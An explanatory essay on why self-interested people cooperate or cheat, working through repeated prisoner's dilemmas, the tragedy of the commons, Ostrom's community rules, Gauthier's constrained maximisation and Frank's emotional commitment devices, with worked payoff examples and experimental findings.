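Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what she gains today by cheating a cooperator, and the denominator is the difference between her payoff from cheating a cooperator and her payoff from mutual defection.

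| Weight on the next round | Keep cooperating | Defect now | Better for her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 5.45 | 5.82 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | Cooperate |

The weight depends on how patient a player is and how likely the two players are to meet again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma points out that the distinction between discounting and the chance of another round matters little mathematically, and we can multiply the two. Take a patient woman with a discount factor of 0.9 who has an even chance of meeting the other player again after each round. Her weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she defects. A much less patient man, with a discount factor of 0.6, cooperates if he has a 95% chance of meeting his partner again, because his weight is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. This may be why, as the same entry mentions, people are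 more courteous in villages than in big cities and tip better in local restaurants.

Foresight alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when players give future payoffs a high weight. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, each gets 1 a round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so mutual defection is an equilibrium however patient the players are. Two far-sighted egoists can therefore fail to start cooperating even though each sees that both would be better off if they did.

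In theory, self-interested players won't cooperate at all in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players will defect then. Since cooperating in the round before can't change that, they will defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players often cooperate until near the end, perhaps because each suspects that the other doesn't reason this way. Even a small chance that the other player will return cooperation can make it worthwhile to keep them cooperating for a while.

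### What players do

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Most of the games were repeated. The experimenters ended these at random, with a probability the players knew, so nobody could tell which round would be the last. Each person played many games against different partners. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

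| | First game | Fifteenth game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation can't be an equilibrium for selfish players | 34% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also the better bet against an unpredictable partner | 54% | 63% |

An "unpredictable partner" here is equally likely to defect in every round or to play Grim. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weight on the next round must be at least 0.6, rather than 0.5, for cooperation to be the better choice.

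With practice, people learned to stop cooperating where it didn't benefit them, so the prospect of future rounds clearly matters. But nearly half of the experienced players defected in games where far-sighted egoists could have cooperated. The payoff for cooperating while the other player defects matters too, although it doesn't appear in the formula for Grim. Dal Bó and Fréchette found very little cooperation in one set of games where a player in that position lost eight times as much as the players stood to gain from cooperating together. These players probably defected because they were afraid of losing out, not because they were short-sighted.

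### One more cow

Self-interest can ruin shared resources such as fisheries and grazing land even when people are far-sighted. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known description of the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to every herdsman in the area. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds when he sells it, but he shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. So he keeps adding animals, and so do all his neighbours.

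Suppose an extra animal is worth 100 to its owner and does 200 worth of damage to the pasture, counting all future years in full. If 100 herders share the damage equally, the owner bears only 2 of it, so he gains 98. If all 100 add an animal, each gains 100 and loses 200. Even if they all foresee this, each is still 98 better off adding his own animal, because he will suffer 198 worth of damage from the others' animals whatever he does.

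Suppose all the damage comes next year. We can see the effect of short-sightedness by comparing a herder who counts the damage in full with one who gives next year a weight of only 0.4.

| | Counts next year in full | Gives next year a weight of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns the whole pasture | 100 − 200 = −100, so leaves it out | 100 − 80 = 20, so adds it |
| Shares it with 99 others | 100 − 2 = 98, so adds it | 100 − 0.8 = 99.2, so adds it |

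A short-sighted man can ruin land that only he owns, but the shared pasture would be ruined even if every herder were far-sighted, because 99% of the damage each one causes would still fall on other people.

If the herders face this choice every season, they could try the same threat as the players of the repeated game. Everyone holds back until somebody adds an animal, and after that they all add one every season. A herder who cheats then gains 98 once and loses 100 in each later season, so he should hold back if he gives next season a weight of at least 98/198, or about 0.49. This threshold is almost the same as in the two-player game, but the threat is much less practical. Somebody has to notice one extra cow among hundreds, the punishment harms 99 innocent herders as well as the culprit, and a single miscount could destroy the pasture. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*,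 surveys such models and stresses that cooperation in a large population depends on how people meet, what they know about each other and which rewards and punishments they can use.

### What Ostrom found

Hardin's herders have no rules and never talk to each other. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied people who share forests, fisheries and water, and found that many of them had made their own rules.

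One of her examples is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. A regulation from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The cows were easy to count, and a local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of each fine. This gave the official a selfish reason to do a job that benefited everybody.

Under a rule like this, if an inspector catches half of the extra animals, a fine of more than 196 makes adding one unprofitable on average, since half of 196 is the 98 that the owner hoped to gain. The rule works even on a herder who never thinks beyond this month, provided the inspector comes soon enough. He needs less foresight than he would in the repeated game because the fine comes quickly, and his neighbours don't have to ruin the pasture to punish him.

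People who share a resource can write their own rules. Ostrom and her colleagues compared irrigation systems in Nepal and found that those run by farmers generally delivered water more effectively than those run by the government. She warned against applying any one solution everywhere, including local control. Successful groups tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules suited to local conditions, people who kept watch, and penalties that started small and grew for repeat offenders.

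Self-interest doesn't explain everything Elinor Ostrom found. In laboratory versions of the commons, anonymous players who couldn't communicate took too much. When they could talk, they took less and earned more, although nobody could enforce their promises. Some players also paid to punish those who took too much. If everyone had been selfish and known when the game would end, talking should have made no difference. The players seem to have kept their word partly because they had given it, and because they trusted the others to do the same.

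Organising also takes practice. Tocqueville noticed that Americans formed associations to build inns, found hospitals and distribute books. When he heard that a hundred thousand of them had publicly promised not to drink spirits, he found it funny and wondered why they didn't just drink water at home. He later realised that they were trying to make sobriety respectable, which none of them could have done alone.

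### Choosing to be trustworthy

Institutions and repeated meetings usually make cheating unprofitable, but Hume's sensible knave still cheats when he can gain by it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a rational person would not. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most in each situation. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return, even if she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else.

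If people could read each other's minds, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward ones. Two constrained maximisers would recognise each other and get 3 each, even in a single game. A straightforward maximiser would get only 1, since nobody would cooperate with him. Gauthier admitted that people aren't this transparent, but thought they were "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are like.

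The outcome depends on how well others can recognise a constrained maximiser. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. With the same payoffs as before, these are their average scores in a single game.

| Chance that a cheat passes as trustworthy | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
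| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Constrained maximisers and cheats do equally well when cheats go undetected 32% of the time. Above that rate, cheats do better. If constrained maximisers are rarer, they have to be better at spotting cheats, because they have fewer good partners to make up for their losses.

Even below 32%, someone who can seem trustworthy without being so does better than someone who is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism objects that if a person acts for long enough as if other people mattered to her, they will cooperate with her whatever her real motives are. Many of them can't see her motives and don't care about them. Gauthier's argument is therefore less persuasive for people who are good at pretending.

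A related problem is why a self-interested person should keep an agreement once her partner has cooperated. She may have good selfish reasons to become someone who keeps agreements, but she gains nothing further by keeping this one. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. This doesn't seem to follow. If a billionaire offered to pay you to become afraid of spiders, it might be rational to accept, but accepting wouldn't make spiders any more dangerous.

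It is also unclear whether a selfish person should choose exactly this disposition. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote computer programs to play the game with conditional strategies, and one did better than his version of constrained maximisation. It cooperated with partners that would defect if it defected, but it defected against those that would cooperate whatever it did, scoring 5 against them where the constrained maximiser scored 3. So a selfish person choosing her character has reason to be fair to people who can retaliate and to exploit those who can't.

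### Guilt, anger and blushing

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions could solve the problem that arises when the time comes to act. He called them commitment devices because they bind people in advance, as the ropes bound Odysseus. Sen used "commitment" in a different sense.

Suppose a woman would feel guilty about cheating a partner who trusted her, and the guilt would lower her welfare by 3 points. Cheating him would then bring her 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If he can see that she would feel this guilt, he can safely cooperate, even if they will never meet again.

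Anger can protect people in a similar way. In one of Frank's examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If he cares only about money, a thief who knows this can steal the briefcase safely. But if everyone knows he would be angry enough to go to court anyway, they will probably leave the briefcase alone, and he won't have to lose the $300.

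In Frank's theory, guilt also helps people act in their long-term interest. People are often tempted to cheat because the profit comes at once and the damage to their reputation comes later, if at all. They may give in even when they know that honesty is the best policy. Guilt makes cheating unpleasant *now*, so an honest person doesn't have to rely on patience or willpower. If Frank is right, the easiest way to keep a good reputation through years of small temptations may be to care about honesty for its own sake. This answers the knave better than an appeal to peace of mind does, because it gives him a reason to envy honest people even if he has no conscience.

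Emotions can attract partners, though, only if other people can detect them. Frank pointed to signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing and movements of facial muscles that few people can control at will, but he didn't claim they were perfect. If almost everyone is honest, people stop checking, and cheats do well. As cheats become more common, careful checking becomes worthwhile, and honest people do better again. Frank therefore expected both honest people and cheats to survive, which implies that some people can get by on only seeming trustworthy.

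Frank and two colleagues tested how well people can predict who will cooperate. Strangers talked for half an hour, then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for money and predicted each other's choices. About 81% of the players whom others expected to cooperate did so. About 57% of those expected to defect did so, compared with 26% of all players. People clearly did better than guessing. But these figures also imply that around six in ten defectors had passed as cooperators, far more than Gauthier's constrained maximisers could tolerate in the example above. People who have known each other for years are presumably harder to fool, but they can also punish each other more easily, so Frank's theory is less needed to explain why they cooperate.

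The kind of honest person Frank describes may do well for herself, but she is no longer an egoist in any ordinary sense. She keeps her promises because she cares about keeping them, and she will sometimes be worse off as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an egoist who converts to morality for selfish reasons can't later refuse a duty on the grounds that it is against her interests. She may be safer remaining an egoist and cooperating most of the time.

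### People who can't pay you back

All these arguments depend on other people's power to reward or punish. An egoist has no reason to save a drowning stranger, even when the rescue would be easy, if nobody is watching and the stranger will never be able to return the favour. If a crowd is watching, he may help because of how the crowd might treat him afterwards. For the same reason, he might give to the local opera house, where he will meet useful people, before he gives to famine relief.

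People who aren't born yet have even less power over him. An old herder with no children can be perfectly prudent, counting every remaining year of his life equally, and still have no selfish reason to care what the pasture will look like in fifty years, when he will be dead.

Last encounters are a problem even between people of equal power. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose corn ripens second won't help first, because he doesn't expect his neighbour to help him the next day. So they both lose their harvest. If they expect to farm side by side for decades, each has a reason to help, because he will want help with next year's harvest. If both know that one of them is selling up in the autumn, that reason disappears. Employers face the same difficulty with staff who have handed in their notice, and shopkeepers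 with customers who are moving away. Someone who is leaving may still care about his reputation, but only if news of what he did will reach the place where he is going.

Secrecy removes even that reason to cooperate. Secrecy is common, since much ordinary honesty concerns things that nobody will check, like the condition of a second-hand car's engine or the hours on a consultant's bill. A town can add cameras and inspectors, but it then has to trust the inspectors to be honest when nobody is checking them.

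Finally, some sacrifices are too large for any later benefit to make up for. Keeping an inconvenient promise is a small sacrifice that may bring years of trust, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade won't live to benefit. Tocqueville thought that many sacrifices could be rewarded only in another world, so he was glad that Americans were religious as well as prudent. But he doubted that even believers were really counting on the reward. He had known devout Christians who constantly forgot themselves in working for other people's happiness and said they did it only to get into heaven, but he wrote that he respected them too much to believe them.
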